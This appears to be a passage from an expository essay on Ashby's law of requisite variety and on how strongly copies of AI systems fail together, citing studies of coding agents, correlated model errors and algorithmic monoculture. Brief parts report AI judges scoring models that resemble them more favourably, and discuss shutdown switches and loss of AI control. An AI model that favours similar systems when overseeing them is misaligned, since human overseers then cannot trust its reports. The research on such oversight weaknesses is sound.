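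Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested evolutionary rescue in 2009 by exposing hundreds of yeast populations to normally lethal salt concentrations. They varied population size and estimated how often mutations allowed cells to survive. Some populations declined and then recovered, within as few as 25 generations. Recovery had a clear size threshold, which agrees well with the theory. A population had to be large enough to include resistant cells and to avoid dying out by chance while they multiplied. But yeast can produce mutants that tolerate the salt, and the experiment does not show how often a population would meet a shock that no available mutation could survive.

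## Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby's law is about regulators, meaning anything that keeps an outcome within limits, such as a thermostat or a pilot. A regulator detects each disturbance and then selects a response to it, whereas bacteria that switch at random prepare for changes they cannot predict.

Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states in a set, or the logarithm of that number. His example is a set of traffic lights with three lamps, which could form eight combinations of on and off. The lights show only four of these (red, red with yellow, green, and yellow), so their variety is 4, or 2 bits.

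### Ashby's game

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derived the law from a game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. Both players can see a table of letters. D picks a row, and R, knowing the row, picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | **a** | c |
| 2 | **a** | c | b |
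| 3 | c | b | **a** |

R can win every time by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. It could also produce *b* every time, or *c*. But if R has to move without seeing D's choice, and D picks rows at random, having three responses is no better than having one. Each column contains a single *a*, so R wins one game in three on average, whatever it does.

R's task is easier if a column has the same outcome in several rows. In another of Ashby's tables, one column gives *a* in four of its five rows, so R can stay in that column unless D picks the other row. To find out when a regulator needs different responses, Ashby assumed that no column contains the same outcome twice. To keep the outcome the same, R must then change its response whenever D changes its move.

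A larger table in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* has nine disturbances, three responses and no repeated outcome in any column. Each outcome can therefore appear in at most three rows. R must accept one outcome in each of the nine rows, so at least three different outcomes remain. In any such table with $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses, R cannot reduce the number of outcomes below $r/c$.

R cannot even get down to three in this particular table. Row 4 offers only *b*, and row 5 only *c* and *q*, and none of these letters occurs in any other row. The best R can do is to leave five outcomes, for example with these responses:

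| Outcome | Rows where R accepts it | R's response in each of those rows |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1, 2, 3 | γ, α, β |
| b | 4 | α |
| c | 5 | α |
| h | 6, 9 | α, γ |
| j | 7, 8 | α, γ |

The law gives a minimum, and a regulator may be unable to reach it.

With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, then

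$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

Ashby summarized his law as "only variety can destroy variety". For example, nine possible disturbances have 3.17 bits of variety and three possible responses have 1.58 bits, so at least 1.58 bits of variety remain in the outcome.

### The law with probabilities

Disturbances are seldom equally likely, so Ashby also derived the law using entropy, the measure of unpredictability in Kelly's and Shannon's work. Let $H(R\mid D)$ be the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The joint entropy of disturbance and response can be split in two ways:

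$$H(D) + H(R\mid D) = H(R) + H(D\mid R)$$

The condition on columns becomes a condition on the outcome $E$. For any fixed response, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance, less an allowance $K$ for cases where different disturbances lead to the same outcome anyway:

$$H(E\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - K$$

Putting the two together, and using the fact that $H(E)$ is never smaller than $H(E\mid R)$, gives

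$$H(E) \ge H(D) + H(R\mid D) - H(R) - K$$

According to *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, Arvid Aulin extended the law by adding the term $H(R\mid D)$, which measures the regulator's ignorance. The term already appears in Ashby's 1956 derivation, but Ashby then concentrated on the case where it is zero.

For example, a heating controller has an outdoor sensor, and the weather has eight equally likely levels, which is 3 bits of disturbance. At any fixed heater setting, each level would leave the house at a different temperature. The table gives the least variation in indoor temperature, in bits, that each of five arrangements could achieve.

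| Arrangement | $H(D)$ | $H(R\mid D)$ | $H(R)$ | $K$ | Least $H(E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed setting | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Four settings, accurate sensor | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Eight settings, accurate sensor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight settings, picked at random | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Four settings, accurate sensor, insulation | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Going from one setting to eight can remove all the variation, as long as the controller picks the right one. If the sensor fails and the controller picks at random, eight settings are no better than one and may well make the temperature vary more. In the last row, insulation makes neighbouring levels of weather indistinguishable indoors, which halves the number of cases the heater has to deal with, so four settings are enough.

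Ashby drew a similar contrast between a tortoise and a fencer. The tortoise's shell provides buffering, $K$, by reducing many kinds of bites and blows to a negligible disturbance without any decision by the tortoise. A fencer without armour relies on responses, $R$, and has to watch the opponent and match every attack with the right parry.

The difference $H(R) - H(R\mid D)$ is the mutual information between the response and the disturbance, so the law can also be written as

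$$H(E) \ge H(D) - I(D;R) - K$$

Apart from buffering, then, the uncertainty a regulator can remove is limited to the amount of information its responses carry about the disturbance. This limit is close to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a paper reprinted in 1991, Ashby recalled noticing the connection only after he had found his own law.

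The connection also means that a regulator's speed matters. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's captain can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and choose one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together these controls carry at most about 6.3 bits a second. If gusts, traffic and shoals require more than that, the captain will fall behind, however skilled he is.

### Many responses or many kinds of individual

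Ashby also gave the example of a press photographer who has to photograph twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance. For all the negatives to be equally sharp and dense, the camera needs at least twenty settings. The photographer could instead use twenty cameras with one setting each, if he could pick up the right one in time, but the law gives no reason to prefer them to a single camera with all twenty settings.

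Variety in Ashby's law means variety of responses, and a population of identical individuals can have a lot of it. One versatile design may satisfy the law where a hundred different but rigid designs do not. The distinction is easy to miss because people also use "variety" for differences between designs. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* begins with the actions available to a control system and ends by recommending as much internal "variety (or diversity)" as possible, to prepare for any contingency. The law supports that recommendation only where more internal diversity brings more useful responses.

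A single versatile design must be able to observe the disturbance before it responds. Ashby's game allows this because D always moves first. The deadly environment used earlier to illustrate Kelly's formula shows what happens when D does not move first. In that environment, individuals suited to the current state leave four offspring each and all others die. We can list the population's possible responses as the columns of a table, with growth factors as the outcomes.

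| State | All common type | All rare type | 80–20 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Rare | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |

A population that observes the state in time can choose between the two uniform columns. A population that must choose without observing it will eventually reach a zero if it uses either one. The mixture is the only column without a zero, so a regulator that cannot observe the state is left with bet hedging. In Ashby's terms, bet hedging is closer to the tortoise's shell than to the fencer's parry, because it makes one unchanging response tolerable in every row.

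A system can regulate itself better by responding to the cause of a disturbance than by waiting for its effects. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood gets colder, but the blood has to cool first. Nerves in the skin react sooner, so when icy air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling beforehand. Conant and Ashby conclude that regulation by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, while regulation by cause can in principle be perfect. Some variation in temperature is harmless to a cow, but a population can't rely on regulation by error if the first error would wipe it out.

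In Ashby's game, R also stays unharmed whatever D does. The corn blight attacked the plants themselves, and a flaw shared by every copy of an AI system could likewise disable the regulator along with all its responses. Ashby's table can represent such a disaster as a row with the same ruinous outcome in every column. More settings on the same machine would not help in that row, but a machine of a different design might, because it could add a column with a better outcome. The law therefore gives no general argument for having different kinds of individual, but it shows that they would be useful against disturbances that the common design cannot detect or survive.

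### What the law leaves open

*W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an entry in an online notebook, describes the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Ashby wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment". Because the law only rules out certain arrangements of a table, no invention can violate it, but it also cannot show that any real regulator will succeed. A heater with a hundred settings cannot cool a house in a heatwave, because all its responses are the wrong kind.

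A constant outcome may also be a bad one. A house that stays at freezing point all winter has no variation in temperature, and a population that dies out in every possible environment has no variation in outcome. Ashby knew this and required a regulator to keep the outcome within an acceptable set. He assumed throughout the book that someone else had already decided what was acceptable.

The analyst also has to supply the list of disturbances. Ashby warned that entropy "cannot be calculated over an incomplete set of possibilities", and that Shannon's results also assume a process whose probabilities have become stable. He told biologists to check these conditions in detail before using the results, because a slight change in the assumptions could turn a statement "from rigorously true to ridiculously false". The conditions fail if the environment produces states missing from the list or if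 its probabilities change over time.

The list can also be too long, as it can for Kelly's formula. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026), a study of urban water systems, treats variety that has no bearing on a system's goals as noise. Principia Cybernetica gives the extreme case of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. With these two actions it still finds food and avoids many different poisons, because most differences in its surroundings don't call for different responses. People often state the law as requiring a regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances. The bacterium shows that this version, which leaves out $K$, is false in general.

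(Counting actions one at a time also makes the bacterium look simpler than it is. Ten successive choices between two actions can produce 1,024 different sequences.)

### Does a good regulator have to be a model?

A regulator with enough responses still needs a way to choose the right one. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that it must therefore be a model of whatever it regulates. In their theorem, each state $s$ of the system has a fixed probability, the regulator picks a response $r$, and the state and response together determine an outcome $z$. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

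Suppose that in a certain kind of weather a controller sometimes picks a setting that heats the house to 20 degrees and sometimes one that heats it to 21. If 20 degrees is the more common temperature over the whole year, the controller could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing 20 in that weather. It was therefore not the best possible regulator. It follows that all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It might still alternate between two settings with identical effects, but it could drop one of them and lose nothing. The simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, which can be written as

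$$r = h(s)$$

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states as seen through the mapping $h$.

The usual criticism is that their title overstates this result. The mapping may discard almost everything about the system. If a house is so well insulated that one setting keeps it at 20 degrees all year, the simplest optimal controller has a dial that never moves, and the theorem's definition counts that dial as a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the true state. It does not show that a regulator with partial information must build an internal picture of what it cannot observe, which is what most people would mean by a model. Finally, the theorem defines success as low entropy, so an autopilot that crashed every flight in the same way would count as optimal.

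Conant and Ashby anticipated part of this. They said that "model" has so many definitions that an author could make almost any claim true by choosing among them. They also acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are always unnecessarily complicated.

The theorem itself is less useful here than one of their qualifications, which is that the proof holds only if the probabilities of the system's states stay constant, or at least change slowly. As they change, the best mapping changes too, so a regulator has to keep revising its mapping. A design that was permanently fixed when it worked perfectly would gradually stop being the best one, even if it met no new kind of disturbance.

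### Responses of the right size

Ashby asked how far a dictator can control a country, and reckoned that Hitler's own power to regulate Germany was that of one man, even though people said his control was total. Any regulation beyond that had to come from other people. Aulin thought that organization could make up for some of the weakness in individual regulators. According to *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn 1993), Aulin proposed that the weaker and more uncertain the regulators are, the more hierarchy they need to achieve the same result.

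A million identical copies of an AI system in a million places could each read the local conditions and respond differently, so a uniform civilization might have an enormous variety of responses at any moment, beyond the capacity of any one person. But the size of the responses also matters, because some disturbances are much larger than others. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) makes this objection to Ashby's law, arguing that control in a complex environment depends on scale as well as variety. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) uses the example of raindrops hitting a surface. Ashby's law does not distinguish between the individual drops, which the surface does not have to respond to, and a large impact, which needs a response on a similarly large scale.

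Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam developed a multi-scale version of the law in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022). Such a law is needed because there is a trade-off between how many independent actions a system can take and how large each one can be. Suppose a thousand people each have a bucket of water, which they can throw or keep. If they all decide for themselves, they make a thousand independent choices and can deal with a thousand small fires in different places, but they can put out a burning house only by luck. If they act in groups of ten, they make only a hundred independent choices, but each can deliver ten buckets. If they all act together, they make a single choice that can deliver a thousand buckets.

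The number of independent choices multiplied by the number of buckets behind each is always a thousand, so coordination on a large scale reduces variety on a small one. This tradeoff holds only at a given moment, since the same people could fight small fires in the morning and form a single line in the afternoon. Identical AI systems should be able to act together easily. They would have more trouble if a large, unfamiliar disturbance required a coordinated response while thousands of smaller ones continued, or if rules designed for coordinated action prevented copies from responding to local conditions.

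### What an AI system can do and what it will do

Several papers from 2026 apply Ashby's law to AI. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, use it to assess AI agents, which are systems that work through long tasks by taking many steps and using software tools. In their version, an agent needs enough variety both in its outputs, $V(\mathcal{O})$, and in the internal states with which it tells situations apart, $V(\mathcal{I})$. The smaller of the two must at least equal the variety of the environment, $V(\mathcal{W})$:

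$$\min\big(V(\mathcal{O}), V(\mathcal{I})\big) \ge V(\mathcal{W})$$

An agent that has a thousand tools but can recognize only ten kinds of situation will react in at most ten ways, unless it acts at random. This reasoning helps identify which part of an agent is holding it back. As a strict requirement, however, it leaves out buffering and counts differences in the environment that don't affect the task, as the common version of Ashby's law does.

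Wang and colleagues also argue that a few tools an agent can combine freely may be more useful than many it uses rigidly. Ten tools, for instance, give up to 1,000 sequences of three. But a larger repertoire takes more effort to search, so they suggest that an agent should normally work with a small set of relevant responses and turn to the full set only when the small one fails. They present these ideas as a position and don't test them with experiments.

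*Pathways to AGI* (2026) applies the law to companies that build AI systems, drawing on the management theorist Stafford Beer. Beer held that an organization remains viable only if it has requisite variety, and the paper argues that an organization can lack it even when its AI system is highly capable. The paper interprets incident reports, simulated attacks and emergency shutdown switches as attempts to create what Beer called algedonic channels, which let alarms bypass routine reporting, where they might be overlooked.

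The distinction most relevant to a uniform civilization is between a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, and its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, where they define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and list requisite variety among the things it depends on. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard will still leave the house cold if a setting never lets it run at full power, or if it measures the temperature only once a year. They argue that Ashby's law applies to effective variety, so responses that a system has but never uses do not count.

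Enforcing agreement about goals can reduce effective variety. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that limits its drivers' discretion, which makes them less likely to act against the company's interests but also less able to deal with the unexpected. Chin and colleagues think this conflict is common, but it is not universal, since an employee may need more freedom to serve the employer's goals well.

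A civilization whose members check one another for any sign of divergence would limit the responses it could use. Suppose its common design has 16 different responses, enough in principle to hold an outcome steady against 16 equally likely disturbances. If the checks permit only four responses, at least four different outcomes will remain possible, even though every copy can still make all 16. The civilization could allow the other twelve in emergencies, but a copy that used one before the others had recognized the emergency would look exactly like a copy that had begun to drift.

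## How far copies of AI systems fail together

More copies of an AI system give little protection if they all fail together, as with plants that all depend on the same weather. Researchers have begun to measure how strongly the failures of today's AI systems are correlated.

### The effective number of copies

Suppose that $n$ units each fail with probability $p$ in some period, and that the failures of any two units have correlation $\rho$. The share of units that fail then has the variance

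$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this formula by adding the variance of every unit to the covariance of every pair. There are $n$ variances but $n(n-1)$ covariances, so the covariances account for almost everything in a large group. Without correlation, the variance would be just $p(1-p)/n$. The effective number of independent units is the size of an uncorrelated group whose failures would vary by the same amount:

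$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less from ten people on one street than from ten people in different towns. With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1, ten units count as 5.3 independent ones, a hundred count as 9.2, and a million count as just under 10. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however large the group is. A correlation of 0.01 would raise this limit to 100, and one of 0.5 would lower it to 2.

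The effective number describes how steady a group's average is, but a civilization also needs to know how likely it is that all its members will fail at once. Engineers often estimate this with a common-cause model. Let each unit fail with probability $p$, and let a fraction $\beta$ of its failures come from causes that strike every unit together. The probability that all $n$ units fail is then roughly

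$$P_{\text{all}} \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)p\big]^n$$

The table uses a failure probability of 0.01, with a tenth of failures shared.

| Units | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.001 |

The second unit makes total failure about nine times less likely, and further units make almost no difference. The probability stays at or above 0.001 per period, however many units there are. If each period is a year, a civilization of any size has at least a 63 percent chance of a total failure within a thousand years.

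In this example, the correlation between two units' failures is also about 0.1, so a million units count as about ten independent ones. But ten independent units would all fail only once in 10²⁰ years, while these million all fail once in a thousand years. The effective number of units is therefore useful for judging how reliable an average is, but it can greatly understate the risk of losing every unit.

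Shared causes can also act more gradually. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each language model's tendency to err as a mixture of a factor $U$ that all the models share and a part $\xi_j$ of its own:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\,U + \sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_j$$

A model errs when $Z_j$, which combines a factor shared by all the models with a part specific to that model, crosses a threshold. An extreme value of the shared factor makes most models err together, but a few may still avoid the error because of their specific parts. The correlation between pairs of models is not enough to tell whether a few models or none would avoid the error in the worst case.

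### Different programmers, same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI could write programs. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. One team's mistake does no harm as long as the other teams make different ones.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that separate teams cannot guarantee this, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their reasoning to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Let $b(x)$ and $t(x)$ be the probabilities that two systems fail on input $x$. Even if neither influences the other, the probability that both fail is

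$$\mathbb{E}[b\,t] = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

Suppose each of two systems fails on 1 percent of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, the covariance is zero and both systems fail on one input in 10,000. If all failures occur in the hardest tenth of inputs, where each system fails 10 percent of the time, both fail on one input in 1,000. The covariance is negative if each system does well where the other does badly. Littlewood and Miller showed that programs developed with deliberately different methods could, in principle, fail together less often than programs that fail independently.

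In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the same program in Pascal without communicating. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In later work, the team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometric calculations.

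In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment but replaced the students with coding agents, which are software that lets a language model write, run and correct programs. They used five agents with 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the same kind of 200-case test. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

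At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs in which the two programs used different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs from different agents also often failed identically.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. In two places, the specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. An ambiguity in the specification about how to compare certain angles caused a smaller group of failures.

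Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs, with the majority deciding the answer.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48 | 17,296 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures per million inputs | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting reduced the mean number of failures by two-thirds, so diversity helped even though the failures were far from independent. But one program produced more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in its group could outvote most of its mistakes. Without that program, the mean for single programs would have been about 173, much closer to the 131 for groups of three.

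A group could not correct a mistake that two of its members shared. Judging by the figures, about 18 of the 48 programs seem to have had much the same fault. If so, 31 percent of groups would contain at least two of those programs, close to the 32 percent that failed at least once.

The experiment used only one specification, and each combination produced only one program. Running the same combination repeatedly would have been a closer test of how often copies fail together. The experiment also doesn't show how often programs fail together in long-running services or when a network breaks down.

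### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The average was 60 percent on the leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong answers. On the leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guesses.

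Models agreed more often on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also erred more alike, even when they came from different companies. On the 71-model leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. The figure is about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Mistakes in the official answers may explain part of the increase, because two accurate models could both choose the right answer and be marked wrong.

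Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right on 81 percent of questions, for example. The measure used in the paper therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and also takes account of how confident each model was in each answer:

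$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Goel and colleagues divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy after the correction for chance. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions.

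The same paper also reports that models judging written answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. This is a problem for AI systems that supervise one another, especially in a uniform civilization, where each system would be judging copies of itself.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited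 number of models would count as 2.6.

A majority vote of the models was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the two most correlated models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

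Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so an "error" could be a reasonable minority opinion. But even on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent models. By a similar calculation, a simulated panel of ten people counted as four to six independent people, which suggests that the questions were not the only source of correlation among the models.

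Other tasks give broadly similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. These results matter for proposals to correct errors by having AI copies vote.

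Models can appear to fail together more often than they do when a study compares their answers instead of their errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that classified software packages, which would make them equivalent to only 1.6 independent models. But this is a correlation between answers, so it includes cases in which the models agreed because they were right.

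### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many separate decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms with common components. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyzed it formally in 2021. Someone rejected by one bank can usually try another, but a second application may not help much if both banks use the same model.

Kim and colleagues simulated this problem with job applications. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the difference may not be entirely due to error.

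Training several models separately can make them less likely to fail together, depending on where their errors come from. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies several models that learn from the same examples. If an error comes from a random choice made during training, the other models may not share it. For instance, if each training run has an independent 20 percent chance of getting a case wrong, three runs will all get it wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

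Further training runs on the same examples give no protection if the examples are the problem. Suppose one case in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, and the models all learn from the same 1,000 random examples. There is a 37 percent chance that no example comes from that group, in which case the data contains no evidence about how to treat it. Reducing this chance to 0.1 percent takes about 6,900 examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data has to grow in this way to reduce shared failures. A civilization could therefore train its minds separately and still leave all of them unprepared for a situation that their shared data doesn't include.

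### Similar answers and shared failures

Models can also respond alike when a question has no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found strong similarities in responses to open-ended requests, both between models and among repeated responses from the same model. In its best-known example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time reportedly fell into just two clusters.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three of the original study's main results. Several methods of analysis contradicted the description of two clusters. The original study had also compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, an easy test because any two metaphors about time will have something in common. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Changing the wording of requests reliably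 made the answers more varied, contrary to the original conclusion that only changes in training would be adequate. The paper leaves open whether the hivemind effect is real.

Even if it is real, similar answers don't necessarily mean shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this connection in September 2026. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured how much structure the responses had in common by compressing them. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of response $x$, and $xy$ is the two responses joined together, their distance is

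$$d(x,y) = \frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns it has already found. If two responses share many patterns, adding the second to the first makes the compressed file only slightly longer, and the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the characters of each response and repeated the measurement so that they could remove similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

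They then gave the models ten separate sets of questions with known answers. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. Pairs whose open-ended responses had less structure in common failed together less often. The correlation between structural difference and shared failure was −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten sets. Correlated failure was about half as high in the least similar band of pairs as in the most similar.

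Differences in meaning, the kind of diversity that *Artificial Hivemind* measured, did not clearly predict shared failure once the analysis adjusted for accuracy. Two models can therefore express different ideas and still have the same weaknesses.

A correlation of −0.216 explains only about 5 percent of the remaining variation in rank between pairs, so the method could help compare models but would miss most of what makes them fail together. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing more distant models makes a group more reliable. They also tested the models without tools or memory, either of which might increase or reduce the differences between working agents.

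### Models trained on one another's output

Correlated errors can build up if AI systems learn from text that other AI systems wrote. A model that has lost something rare will leave it out of the text it produces, so later models cannot learn it from that text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether a group of different models could slow this loss.

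The experimenters started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. Each model trained on its own part and then wrote new text. The experimenters combined and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models, and trained them again. They repeated this for ten rounds, measuring after each round how well the models predicted real text not used in training. They ran the experiment with two kinds of model, OPT-125M and GPT-2, each with about 125 million adjustable numbers.

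Hodel and West measured diversity as an effective number of models, using the entropy of the models' shares $w_m$:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_m w_m \ln w_m\right)$$

This effective number depends on how evenly a group is divided among models, whereas the earlier formula depends on correlation. Four equally common models have an effective number of 4. If one model makes up 97 percent of the group and three others make up 1 percent each, the effective number is about 1.2. The experiment used equal shares, so its effective numbers were 1, 2, 4 and 16.

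An effective number of 4 models gave the best average performance over all ten rounds for both OPT-125M and GPT-2. A single model was best only over fewer than four rounds for OPT-125M and fewer than three for GPT-2. The group of 16 started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved later. When Hodel and West extended the OPT-125M experiment to 20 rounds, the best level of diversity kept rising.

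The result resembles bet hedging in that diversity lowers performance at first but raises it over a longer period. The benefits were larger with a 350-million-parameter model and more text, and they persisted when a tenth of the training text in each round was real. But even the larger model was tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured how well models predicted Wikipedia text, not whether they could survive an unexpected danger. It supports having several different sources of knowledge, but it doesn't show that four is the right number for any other system.

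### The case for uniform systems

Copies can become different over time. Hodel and West's models all began as identical copies, and training them on different text was enough to make a group of them outperform a single model. An agent's instructions, tools and memories can also affect what it does, so Tieman and Markou argue that researchers should compare whole agents, not just the models inside them. A civilization could give its copies different experiences and still keep their basic design.

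Kohli found that new wording and more randomness in the answers hardly changed the correlation between models, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. Each change applied to all nine models at once, so the experiment didn't test whether giving each model different instructions would help.

Differences between AI systems make them less likely to fail together only if those differences affect the cause of the failure. Ron and colleagues varied the agent, the model and the programming language, but many programs still had the same geometric mistake. Ghanem points out that two companies can be fully independent as organizations and still use the same model, or models trained on the same public data. Conventional software tools and mathematical proofs can provide checks that are more independent for the kinds of error they cover, but they cannot correct a wrong specification,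 because a program can satisfy it perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

Communication can also undo some of the benefit of different experiences. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which similar models have the same weakness, from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors. A civilization that constantly corrected copies that diverged might increase both risks.

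Uniformity makes testing more efficient. Suppose a civilization can run 1,000 tests, and each test of a flawed design has a 1 in 500 chance of revealing the flaw. If every member uses that design, all the tests go to it, and the chance of finding the flaw is 86 percent. If the tests are divided equally among ten designs and one has the flaw, the chance is only 18 percent, although fewer members then depend on the flawed design. Once engineers find a flaw in a uniform system, they can also send the same repair to every copy.

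Better testing could make up for a large share of common failures. In the common-cause model, the lowest possible chance of total failure is $\beta p$, the fraction of failures that are shared multiplied by each unit's failure probability. A varied group whose units each have a failure probability of 0.01 and share a tenth of their failures has a minimum of 0.001. A uniform group in which every failure is shared has the same minimum if testing reduces each unit's failure probability to 0.001.

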